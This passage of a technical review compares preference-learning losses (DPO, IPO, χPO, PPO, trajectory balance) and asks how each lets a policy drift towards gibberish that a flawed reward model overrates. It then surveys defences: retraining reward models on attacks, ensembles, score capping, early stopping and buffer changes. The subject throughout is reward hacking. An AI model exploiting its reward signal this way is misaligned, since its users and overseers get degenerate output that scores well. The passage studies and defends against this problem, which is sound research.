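The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the network can represent the ideal policy, and training minimises the loss. Developers often break the second condition by using pairs written by other models. The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown in practice, and choosing β without it gives a somewhat weaker limit. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points, so the formula describes how the shortfall shrinks with more data but is no use for calculating its size.

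The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes that raters make consistently. If people choose long answers over good ones, the "true" reward in the theorem includes their preference for length, and χPO learns it too. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer a guarantee based on single-policy coverage for preferences that no single score can describe, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also proved that adding a term for the likelihood of preferred answers to DPO does not, in general, provide such a guarantee, although that term did prevent the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment.

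*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to comparisons with corrupted labels or labels randomly flipped to protect raters' privacy. It replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared error on the predicted preference. This error has a maximum, so one wrong label can do only limited damage.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task that Rafailov and colleagues used. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the figures are averages over three runs.

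| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between the methods is within the noise. χPO holds up better under bad settings, but it reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, and still lost 8 points over four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, χPO also has a stronger penalty than DPO, because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. A comparison at equal KL would show how much of the benefit comes from the form of the penalty and how much from its strength.

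DPO's win rate of 0.5% is about as low as the 0.37% that Fu and colleagues measured after their PPO run collapsed. A policy can therefore deteriorate almost completely without a separate reward model to exploit, although the win rate alone does not show that DPO's summaries were meaningless.

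## Trajectory balance, DPO and PPO given the same flawed score

The trajectory-balance loss, the DPO loss and the KL penalty usually added to PPO all include the reference policy's probability of each response, so the reference policy cannot by itself make DPO safer than trajectory balance. Bartoldson and colleagues note that all three methods also share an optimum in principle, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

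On fresh samples, trajectory balance also pushes the policy in the same average direction as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) shows that its gradient equals that of KL-penalised REINFORCE, up to a constant factor, with β · log Z(x) as the baseline (a value subtracted from the reward to reduce noise). PPO builds on the same gradient, but it uses a critic to supply the baseline and limits how far each batch can move the policy.

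Methods that share an optimum don't necessarily reach it. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO and DPO fell well short of the best possible reward at each level of KL divergence, even after an extensive search over settings. If the methods are affected differently by the same overrated gibberish, the difference must lie in what information each one uses from the score and where it gets its training responses.

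### Trajectory balance as a loss on pairs

DPO trains on pairs, and trajectory balance can be written as a loss on pairs too. Take a good answer A and a piece of gibberish G, and for each response let

u = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

With only these two responses in the batch, the estimate of log Z is minus the average of u(A) and u(G). The residuals are then half the difference between u(G) and u(A), one positive and one negative. Averaging their squares gives

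loss = ¼ · (d − Δ/β)².

Here Δ is the score gap r(G) − r(A), and d is the difference between the two log-ratios, which is the number of nats G has gained on A since the start of training. The loss is a quarter of the squared difference between d and the gain implied by Δ.

With K responses, the loss is the sum of (d − Δ/β)² over all pairs, divided by K². In the earlier batch of 19 equally good answers and one piece of gibberish, all of the initial loss comes from the 19 pairs that contain the gibberish, because the other 171 pairs have no score gap.

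*REBEL* (2024) uses nearly the same loss as trajectory balance, fitting the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference in their rewards. But it measures each log-ratio against the policy from the previous training round, whereas trajectory balance keeps the original reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) separates methods with a fixed reference, such as DPO and IPO, from methods like REBEL that reset it.

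Resetting the reference weakens its protection against gibberish. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of G against A by another exp(Δ/β), so five such rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.2. In the earlier three-response example, that raises the share of gibberish from 0.1% to 79%.

### How much of the score each loss uses

Suppose G is labelled as the preferred response in a pair. The IPO loss is (βd − 1)², which equals β² · (d − 1/β)². Apart from a constant factor, this is the two-response trajectory-balance loss with Δ set to 1, so IPO treats every pair as if the scores differed by one point. The DPO loss is −log σ(βd), which doesn't include the score gap. The scores affect it only through their order, which determines which response is preferred.

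As in the three-response example, the reference policy writes the good answer 6,000 times as often as the gibberish, a difference of 8.7 nats in log-probability. The table shows how each loss treats this pair with β = 0.1 when the reward model scores the gibberish higher. The 26.3-point gap is the difference in score between Zhang, Huo and colleagues' strongest gibberish and GPT-5's answers. The third column compares the initial push on this pair with the push on an ordinary pair whose scores differ by one point.

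| Loss | Score gap | Initial push, relative to an ordinary pair | Gain at which the push stops | Odds of gibberish against good answer at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 nat | 1 to 2,200 |
| Trajectory balance | 2 | 2 | 20 nats | 81,000 to 1 |
| Trajectory balance | 26.3 | 26.3 | 263 nats | 10^110 to 1 |
| IPO | Any | 1 | 10 nats | 3.7 to 1 |
| DPO | Any | 1 | Never | No limit |

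Trajectory balance is the most sensitive to extreme scores. If a batch contains 99 ordinary pairs and one with a score gap of 26.3, that one pair accounts for 21% of the total initial weight under trajectory balance, compared with 1% under DPO or IPO. DPO's weight on a pair is β · σ(−βd), which starts at β/2 and cannot exceed β, however wrong the score is.

Small scoring errors affect trajectory balance the least. If the gibberish outscores the good answer by 0.1, trajectory balance still leaves it 2,200 times rarer than the good answer, while IPO makes it more likely than the good answer and DPO keeps raising its probability. A larger β helps trajectory balance and IPO but not DPO. At β = 1, gibberish that outscores the good answer by 2 is still about 800 times rarer under trajectory balance and 2,200 times rarer under IPO, but DPO still raises its probability without limit. Rafailov and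 colleagues explain that IPO's inventors chose a fixed margin for this reason, arguing that DPO's loss does not effectively enforce the KL limit.

The missing stopping point matters less when the gibberish is rarer. In this example, G overtakes A at a margin of 0.87, where DPO's push is still 59% of its initial strength. The repetitive 2,048-token string discussed earlier starts about 700 nats behind. With β = 0.03, DPO would need a margin of 21 for the string to overtake, and by then the push would have shrunk to less than two billionths of its initial strength. Under trajectory balance with a score gap of 26.3, the target gain would be 877 nats, enough for the string to overtake. The policy would almost never generate such a string itself, so this case arises only if the string enters the training data from elsewhere.

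### Online DPO and the flipped label

The gibberish in the pair above is marked as preferred, which would rarely happen in offline DPO with human labels. A person who saw both responses would pick the good answer, and each update on the pair would lower the odds of the gibberish. Offline DPO mostly fails by letting text that appears in no comparison gain probability.

Online DPO reintroduces the flawed score because a reward model scores two responses that the policy generates to a prompt, and the trainer applies the DPO loss with the higher-scoring one as the preferred response. In a version by Guo and colleagues, a language model picks the better response instead. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that this version also works with the IPO and SLiC losses. A judge that can be fooled by an empty opening phrase would flip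 preference labels just as a reward model would.

Developers have good reasons to generate new pairs anyway. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), another survey, reports Song and colleagues' finding that offline DPO needs data covering the full range of possible responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Like trajectory balance, online DPO can correct a drift towards text absent from the original comparisons, but only where the reward model ranks that text correctly. Random tokens usually score low, so online DPO would make them less likely. Gibberish that the reward model overrates would be labelled the better response whenever it was paired with a good answer.

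These labels also stop online DPO from converging to the shared optimum. If the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that G won with probability σ(Δ), the average DPO loss would be smallest at βd = Δ, which is where trajectory balance stops. With a gap of 0.1, G would win 52.5% of the time and gain only one nat at β = 0.1. But a trainer that always prefers the higher score makes G win every time. In the limit, this puts all the probability on the top-scoring response for any β, even if the reference policy hardly ever writes that response. At β = 1, the three-response target contains 0.1% gibberish, while online DPO with these labels would eventually produce only gibberish. Real runs stop long before that limit, so the result depends heavily on how many times the policy generates the gibberish.

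*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested generating four responses per prompt instead of two and training on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The score gap within each pair roughly doubled, and the policy reached the same win rate in about half the time, but it moved further from the reference policy. This change would also make flipped labels more common. If 1% of a policy's responses were overrated gibberish, about 2% of ordinary pairs would include one. With the best and worst of four, almost 4% of pairs would, and the gibberish would be the preferred response in all of them. The change is therefore a form of reward priority, applied when the trainer forms pairs instead of when it samples a buffer.

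### PPO's limits on step size

PPO uses the size of the score, as trajectory balance does. It multiplies each gradient by the advantage, which is the reward minus the critic's prediction, so a wildly overrated response gets a much larger push than a slightly overrated one. It then limits how much the policy can change in response to each batch. Let ρ be a response's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it, and let a be its advantage. PPO maximises

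min(ρ · a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · a),

where the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an overrated response stops gaining once ρ reaches 1.2, a rise of 0.18 nats. If no step overshoots this limit, gaining 8.7 nats takes at least 48 batches that contain the gibberish. A single freak sample therefore cannot do much harm, whereas a trainer with a replay buffer could raise the same stored response at every update.

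This protection is incomplete. PPO usually applies the limit to each token separately, so the probability of a long response can rise by a far larger factor per batch than that of a short one. The limit also has no effect on the first step after generation, because ρ is then exactly 1. A trainer that takes only one step per batch therefore never reaches the limit, and its main restraints are the KL penalty and the learning rate.

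Without clipping, stale responses can make the problem worse. Methods that correct for staleness multiply each update by ρ, so a response that has become 100 times more likely counts 100 times as much. In a batch with 99 other responses of weight 1, it would carry about half the total weight, and the effective sample size would be only about four. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that effective sample size reliably predicts how noisy REINFORCE and GRPO updates become when training runs behind generation. Lowering the learning rate as the effective sample size fell, together with using a better baseline, kept training stable even 128 steps behind. They tested mathematics, reasoning and tool use, but an overrated response could plausibly get a large weight too, since training keeps making it more likely.

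The table sets the methods side by side, assuming a fixed reference policy.

| Method | Training responses | Use of the score | Where the push stops | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with a buffer | Fresh and stored | Size | At Δ/β | One extreme score dominates the batch |
| PPO with a KL penalty | Fresh | Size | At Δ/β on average, with a limit per batch | The policy drifts towards overrated text that it already writes |
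| Online DPO | Fresh | Order | Nowhere | Slightly overrated text keeps gaining |
| Online IPO | Fresh | Order | At 1/β | Slightly overrated text gains as much as extremely overrated text |
| Offline DPO | Fixed human comparisons | None | Nowhere | Text outside the comparisons gains |

### What staleness does to PPO and online DPO

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how well several methods tolerate old data. They trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They relabelled the human comparisons with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard, and trained a 410-million-parameter proxy on the new labels. The win rate is the share of summaries that the gold model scored above the human-written ones. They approximated KL with the starting model's perplexity on the trained policy's summaries, which is higher when the starting model assigns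 the text lower probability.

In each round, the policy generated N batches and then trained on them one after another, so a larger N meant older data. PPO performed best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, and its performance declined gradually as N rose to 64. Yet the results for every N lay on the same curve of win rate against KL from the reference policy, so older data slowed PPO's progress along the curve without making its summaries worse at a given KL.

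Online DPO tolerated old data best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. PPO and RLOO had already lost much of their performance at smaller values. (RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that uses the scores of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline.) Training the model to imitate the better of two responses also worked poorly with old data, so generating two responses per prompt does not explain online DPO's advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the contrast between the preferred and rejected response.

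The result is encouraging for trajectory balance, which makes the same kind of contrast, though the experiment did not include it. The form of CoPG (contrastive policy gradient) tested here lacks trajectory balance's stopping point, because it multiplies the gradient by the score difference between two responses, and this factor does not shrink as the better response becomes more likely. Its win rate fell to zero at N = 16. A version of RLOO that applied PPO's limit on ρ to whole responses remained robust.

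Old data harmed larger policies less, and at 2.8 billion parameters even training with N = 64 ended close to the best result. Larger reward models reduced over-optimisation, with policies reaching the same win rate at a lower KL, but did not reduce the harm from old data. Reusing each batch for two or three updates raised the smaller models' win rate for a given number of samples, but also raised the KL at a given win rate.

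In a larger test, the team trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B. Online DPO won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, whether or not generation ran in parallel with training. PPO won about 53% despite a similar reward-model score, which could mean that it exploited the reward model more. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the gap to PPO's instability and the difficulty of tuning it. A preference for longer answers could also explain it, because GPT-4o judged the comparisons and PPO's answers averaged about 225 tokens, against almost 290 for online DPO.

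### Trajectory balance against the others

Bartoldson and colleagues repeated the summarisation task with TBA, using the same starting models and gold reward model, and took the results for the other methods from Noukhovitch and colleagues. The starting model had a win rate of 0.25 and a perplexity of about 1.08.

| Method | Win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TBA | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| PPO | 0.86 | 1.14 |
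| Online DPO | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| RLOO | 0.82 | 1.13 |

TBA's only lead over PPO is 0.01 in perplexity, and its lead over online DPO is one point of win rate, though Bartoldson and colleagues describe it as dominating the other methods on both measures. They report no repeated runs for this comparison, and they lengthened TBA's training to 625 updates after finding that this raised the win rate with little effect on perplexity. The result is weak evidence for any ranking among the top three, but it is good evidence that trajectory balance can match PPO while training on partly old data, since the other three results come from on-policy training.

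TBA has a clearer advantage in speed, running about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that TBA reached higher win rates than online DPO across a range of perplexities. However, they produced TBA's range by varying the length of training, the number of searchers and the schedule for β, while online DPO's range came from using increasingly old data. Part of the difference in win rates may therefore reflect what each team chose to vary.

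On school mathematics problems, TBA averaged 54.6% accuracy over three runs, against 52.6% for asynchronous online DPO, 50.3% for PPO and 50.0% for RLOO. A program checks these answers, so flawed scores don't explain the gap. In the published version, Bartoldson and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that its accuracy stayed high as the data grew older.

Neither team planted adversarially high-scoring responses in these runs or counted meaningless ones. The most extreme meaningless responses were also unlikely in the summarisation task, because summaries could be at most 128 tokens long, and the strings in Zhang, Huo and colleagues' truncation test scored below good answers until they were more than 1,792 tokens long. Noukhovitch and colleagues also gave a fixed penalty score of −1 to any summary that reached the limit without ending.

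The published measures would reveal random-looking text but not a small amount of repetitive text. If 1% of TBA's summaries had been random-looking tokens at 10 nats each, the perplexity would have risen from 1.13 to about 1.25 or more, so such text was probably rare. Repetitive text at 0.1 nats per token would have left the perplexity almost unchanged. If it made up 1% of the summaries, it would have lowered the win rate by less than one point, which is smaller than the difference between TBA and online DPO.

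## Defences in the scores, the objective and the buffer

Defences against text that the reward model overrates can change the scores, the training objective or the buffer. Changing the scores most directly addresses the cause, because trajectory balance, PPO and online DPO all inherit the reward model's errors.

### Retraining the reward model on its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues designed Adv-RM both to attack reward models and to repair them. The method keeps an attack only if the target reward model scores it above average and the two reward models disagree about it far more than they do about ordinary answers. Each successful attack is then paired with an ordinary answer of above-average score, which is marked as the preferred response. Nobody has to label these pairs. The team added about 1,000 of them to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked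 it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against the repaired reward model and a conventional one. On real preference data, the repaired model let policies improve on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic setting, where a gold reward model supplied the labels, peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was therefore that quality declined later and less. The score on RewardBench, a public benchmark, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, which is further evidence that accuracy on fixed data predicts robustness poorly.

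Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacks are similar and the reward model overfits to them. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

The failed third attack shows only that this search had stopped working. Adv-RM's attacker writes text that a language model would produce, so the retraining may not protect against the token strings that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found. They suggest training reward models on those strings too, but leave it to future work. Because attacks transfer weakly between reward models, developers would probably have to repeat the procedure for each new one.

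### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should cancel some of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out summarisation comparisons, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

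Ensembles of five reward models beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members shared a pretrained model. None of the ensembles eliminated over-optimisation. Summaries still became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy, because every member had learned the same bias.

Whether gibberish outscores a good answer can depend on the rule for combining the reward models' scores. Suppose five reward models all score a good answer at 0, while one scores a piece of gibberish at 26.3 and the other four score it at −5. The gibberish's mean score is 1.3, which is higher than the good answer's. Its median (−5) and its mean minus the standard deviation (about −11) are both lower. But if all five models score the gibberish at 2, all three rules give 2, and the agreement makes the error look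 like a reliable judgement.

Taking the median of the reward models' scores also requires the models to share a zero point for each prompt, which Bradley–Terry training does not set. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, for the exact target distribution, the quality of a policy trained on an ensemble's mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the average score over all the reward models the ensemble is drawn from. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models in the ensemble. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble reaches the biased policy more reliably. The theorem is little help in choosing n, because the worst-case constant in its bound is about 10^22 when scores range up to 5 in magnitude and β = 0.2. The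 researchers ran no ensemble experiments.

Five reward models take more computation to train and run than one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists lighter alternatives, in which the members share most of one network, differ only in small added weights, or have their parameters averaged into a single model. These alternatives all rely on a shared pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that many of the errors members have in common begin there.

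### Capping and reshaping scores

Bounding the scores limits how much any one of them can distort the target policy. If every score lies between 0 and B, then exp(score/β) lies between 1 and exp(B/β), and Z(x) is at least 1. A response is therefore at most exp(B/β) times as likely under the target as under the reference policy, and the KL divergence between the two is at most B/β.

In the earlier three-response example, the good answer, the bland one and the gibberish score 1, 0 and 3, and at β = 0.2 the target contains 79% gibberish. Capping scores at 1 reduces this to 0.02%, because the gibberish then scores the same as the good answer and stays 6,000 times rarer. With a cap of 2, the target contains 2.4% gibberish at β = 0.2 but 79% at β = 0.1. The cap works well only if it is close to the score of a good answer.

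That score varies between prompts. On the Llama reward model that Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5, but its story about a girl and her dog scored 30.6. Capping every prompt at 17.5 would give the same score to all stories that would otherwise score higher, but a cap of 31 would leave the highest-scoring gibberish 13.5 points ahead of a typical GPT-5 answer.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, worked out the best way to use the range from 0 to B for each prompt. Raising the score of one response changes the policy's average utility by

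π(y|x) · (utility of y − average utility) / β.

This is positive for every response better than the policy's current average and negative for every response worse than it. The best choice is therefore to give B to responses with utility above a threshold and 0 to those below it, where the threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy. Because the hard step is sensitive to small changes near the threshold, the method uses a smooth version in practice.

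They tested the rule without training any policy, using two methods that steer a fixed model's choice of each token towards higher reward. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts.

| Scores used for steering | Method ARGS | Method CD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Threshold at the average of the samples | 3.30 | 3.18 |
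| Optimal threshold, smoothed | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Plain capping lost almost all of the gain with one method, probably because it removes distinctions among good answers. These averages come from the same learned reward model that guided the steering. As a separate check, GPT-4 rated the threshold method's answers as equal to or better than those of the unshaped methods in about 67% of comparisons.

The theory assumes that the learned score is the user's true utility, so its only protection against an overrated response is the bound B. In the three-response example, the optimal threshold stays below the good answer's score as long as B/β is less than about 7.6, and gibberish stays at 0.02%. Above that value, the best policy by the learned score boosts only the gibberish, whose share jumps to 17% and reaches 69% at B/β = 10. The researchers' shortcut of estimating the threshold from ten sampled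 responses would usually prevent this, because the sample would almost never include gibberish this rare.

For training, Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded score that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Wang, Lin and colleagues leave training with their own rule to future work. They also warn that when each prompt's scores are rescaled by their minimum and maximum, one extreme score squeezes all the others into a narrow range.

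### Stopping early and choosing β

Some defences change the loss. GFlowRL's clipping weakens the update that makes an overrated response more likely, without reversing it, and χPO limits how much more likely such a response can become. The simplest alternative is to keep the loss and stop training before quality falls. In Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary runs against learned reward models, performance peaked after about 50 steps in the synthetic setting and 80 on real data. Adv-RM raised peak quality only slightly in the synthetic setting, so stopping the ordinary run there at exactly the right step would have worked nearly as well.

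The proxy reward is still rising at that step, so finding it requires a measure of true quality. The right step also depends on how the trainer samples. As in the earlier example of an interrupted run, a stopping point that is safe for uniform sampling may be far too late for softmax sampling.

β can be chosen before any training if gold scores are available for some of the reference policy's responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that the change in gold reward at the target distribution equals the covariance, over responses from the reference policy, between the gold reward and the weight exp(proxy reward/β)/Z(x). A developer can therefore sample responses, score them with both reward models and estimate the result for every β at once. The corresponding estimate for the proxy reward usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for small β.

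A sample of that size can miss the responses that matter. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, the true change in average quality is −0.39. The gibberish appears once in 10,000 responses, so there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples contain none of it. In that case, the estimated change is about +0.40.

### Hedging in best-of-n

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice for best-of-n, where the developer picks n instead of β. They proved that the average gold reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak using responses with both proxy and gold scores.

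Suppose the top 1% of responses by proxy score are worthless, and the quality of every other response equals its percentile, from 0 to 0.99. With n samples, the average quality is

n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1).

This rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.81 at n = 10, then falls to 0.36 at n = 100. The best n is generally close to one over the square root of the worthless share, so it would be about 100 if that share were only 1 in 10,000.

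The method also covers soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and randomly selects one, favouring higher scores, and a variant in which n is also random. This variant closely approximates the exact target distribution under a KL penalty, so a developer can adjust the strength of optimisation without training a new policy.

Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on learned reward models. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, hedging found the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and use the reference policy. Like early stopping, the method needs gold scores for calibration. It chooses one setting for the average prompt, so it can still fail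 on prompts where worthless responses are unusually common.

### Keeping updates near a trusted direction

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting changes in a policy's weights to a few directions. The method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and records how each weight matrix changes. It then uses a standard decomposition to separate each change into directions, ordered by how much of the change they account for. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along the top 1, 5 or 10 directions.

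The idea came from comparing a clean run with one that showed reward hacking. In the clean run, the main direction of change at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the main direction at step 80, where 1 means the directions are identical. In the reward-hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1.

They tested the method on mathematics problems with a planted loophole in the prompt, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. True reward in ordinary training peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. It also ended at zero with two existing methods for stabilising training. With five trusted directions, true reward peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. The proxy reward eventually began to rise in the runs with five and ten directions, so the method delays exploitation of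 the loophole but may not prevent it.

This preliminary workshop paper did not use a learned reward model, but a trainer could project the gradient of trajectory balance in the same way. This would block gibberish only if the updates that produce it lie outside the directions learned from good text, which the experiment could not show. Updates that make a model repeat a familiar phrase, for example, might lie within those directions.

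### Searching near known sequences

Scientists who design DNA and proteins face a similar problem, because laboratory measurements are expensive and the networks that predict them fail on unfamiliar sequences. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, keep the search close to sequences that someone has measured. Their method, δ-conservative search, works as follows:

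1. Pick a measured sequence, favouring those with high scores.
2. Hide each of its tokens with probability δ.
3. Let the policy fill the gaps from left to right.
4. Train the policy on the new sequence with trajectory balance.

When an ensemble's predictions for the measured sequence disagree, the method lowers δ so that the new sequence stays closer to the measured one. The default δ is 0.5 for short DNA and RNA sequences and 0.05 for proteins. At 0.05, the method changes about 12 positions in a protein of length 238.

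For one DNA task, experiments had measured every possible eight-letter sequence, so Kim and colleagues could check the predictor against those measurements. It was accurate on its training data and became less accurate on sequences further from that data. On this task, conservative search found better sequences than ordinary GFlowNet training. On two protein tasks, conservative search beat the best sequence in the starting data in the first round, while most other methods never did.

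The loss would carry over to text unchanged, since a sequence of fixed letters, like a sentence, can be built from left to right in only one way. The editing step would not, because the policy fills each gap without seeing the fixed text that follows, so a word replaced mid-sentence may not fit the rest. In the biological setting, the true scoring function also evaluated 128 new sequences after each of ten rounds, and the predictor trained on the results. An equivalent safeguard for text would need people to judge new responses throughout training.

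Kim and colleagues also choose starting sequences by rank instead of by the size of the score, and this part transfers more easily. If 100 entries have different scores and the top one counts as rank 0, their formula gives it about 19% of draws, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 26. Unlike TBA's softmax rule, ranking therefore limits the effect of extreme scoring errors, but it increases the effect of small ones.

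### Training without a proxy

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Proxy*, avoid scoring new objects during training. Their method, TD-GFN, uses a fixed dataset of objects, the steps that built them and their recorded rewards. It estimates which steps tend to lead to high-reward objects, removes the least promising steps from the search, and trains only on objects in the dataset. The estimates determine where to train, but only recorded rewards enter the gradient, so errors in the estimates cannot directly change an object's target probability.

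On a molecule-design task with 1,500 recorded examples, the 100 best molecules from TD-GFN had an average reward of 7.45. A GFlowNet trained against a learned proxy averaged 7.28 and needed about 16 times as many training trajectories. The "true" reward in this task was a network trained on 300,000 molecules, so the comparison could not reveal errors in that network. On a small grid with exact rewards, TD-GFN recovered all 16 high-reward regions from data that covered only six.

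Much of TD-GFN has no equivalent in text, because it chooses among different ways to build the same object and a response can be built in only one way. Sampling stored responses by recorded reward and ruling out unpromising tokens would still apply. The recorded rewards would also have to come from people, who usually supply comparisons instead of numerical scores. Offline DPO already trains on such comparisons without a proxy, but it lets text outside the data gain probability. TD-GFN's removal of unpromising steps might reduce that problem, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on language.

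### Three changes to a text buffer

TBA's buffer could be more robust if it capped scores, rescored stored responses with a second reward model, or rejected text that is too improbable under the reference policy. The results below are derived from the formulas for sampling and the target distribution. None of the experiments described so far tested these changes in a text buffer.

As before, the buffer holds 99 good answers that score 1 and one piece of gibberish that scores 3. The reference policy writes the gibberish once in 10,000 times, and β = 0.2. The second reward model gives the good answers 1 and the gibberish −1, and the trainer uses the lower of the two scores.

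| Change | Gibberish's share of draws | Gibberish's target probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (softmax sampling) | 7% | 69% |
| Cap at 1 for sampling only | 1% | 69% |
| Cap at 1 for sampling and in the loss | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cap at 2 for sampling and in the loss | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Lower of two scores, for sampling and in the loss | 0.1% | Less than 0.000001% |
| Minimum reference probability that excludes the gibberish | 0% | Not constrained by the loss |

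Capping only the sampling weights slows the rise in the probability of gibberish but does not change its final value. It might have no effect in TBA's summarisation runs, where sampling 20 responses may take every one stored for a prompt. The cap has to apply to the score in the loss as well. It should also be set separately for each prompt, for instance at the median of the stored scores, although a good answer and an excellent one would then receive the same score.

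Rescoring takes little compute because the text already exists, and it can undo earlier damage. Suppose training has already raised the gibberish's log-probability relative to the good answers by 10 nats, matching its false score. The corrected score puts the target 10 nats below the starting point, so further training on the same stored response lowers its relative log-probability by 20 nats. This works only if the trainer keeps the response and continues to draw it. Softmax sampling would now draw it only about once in 700 times, so a developer should sample corrected responses deliberately.

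The second reward model must not share the first one's error. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that different pretraining should help, and the weak transfer of Adv-RM's attacks should help too. Zhang, Huo and colleagues fooled both a Llama and a Qwen reward model, but they trained a separate attacker for each, so it is unclear whether either model would have given a low score to the gibberish that fooled the other. The two scores also need a common zero point and scale for each prompt before the trainer can take the lower one.

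A minimum reference probability is the weakest of the three. The limit has to apply per token, because a limit on the whole response would exclude long answers. Random-looking text averages about 10 nats of negative log-probability per token, so a limit of 5 would exclude it. But the repetitive 2,048-token string described earlier would pass, because it averages only 0.34 nats per token, less than the 0.69 nats of ordinary text whose tokens each have a probability of one half. Checking every stretch of 50 tokens would catch the string's improbable opening, but not a bare "Thought Process:". The limit would also exclude good answers that the reference policy rarely produces, which are the most important ones to find during training.
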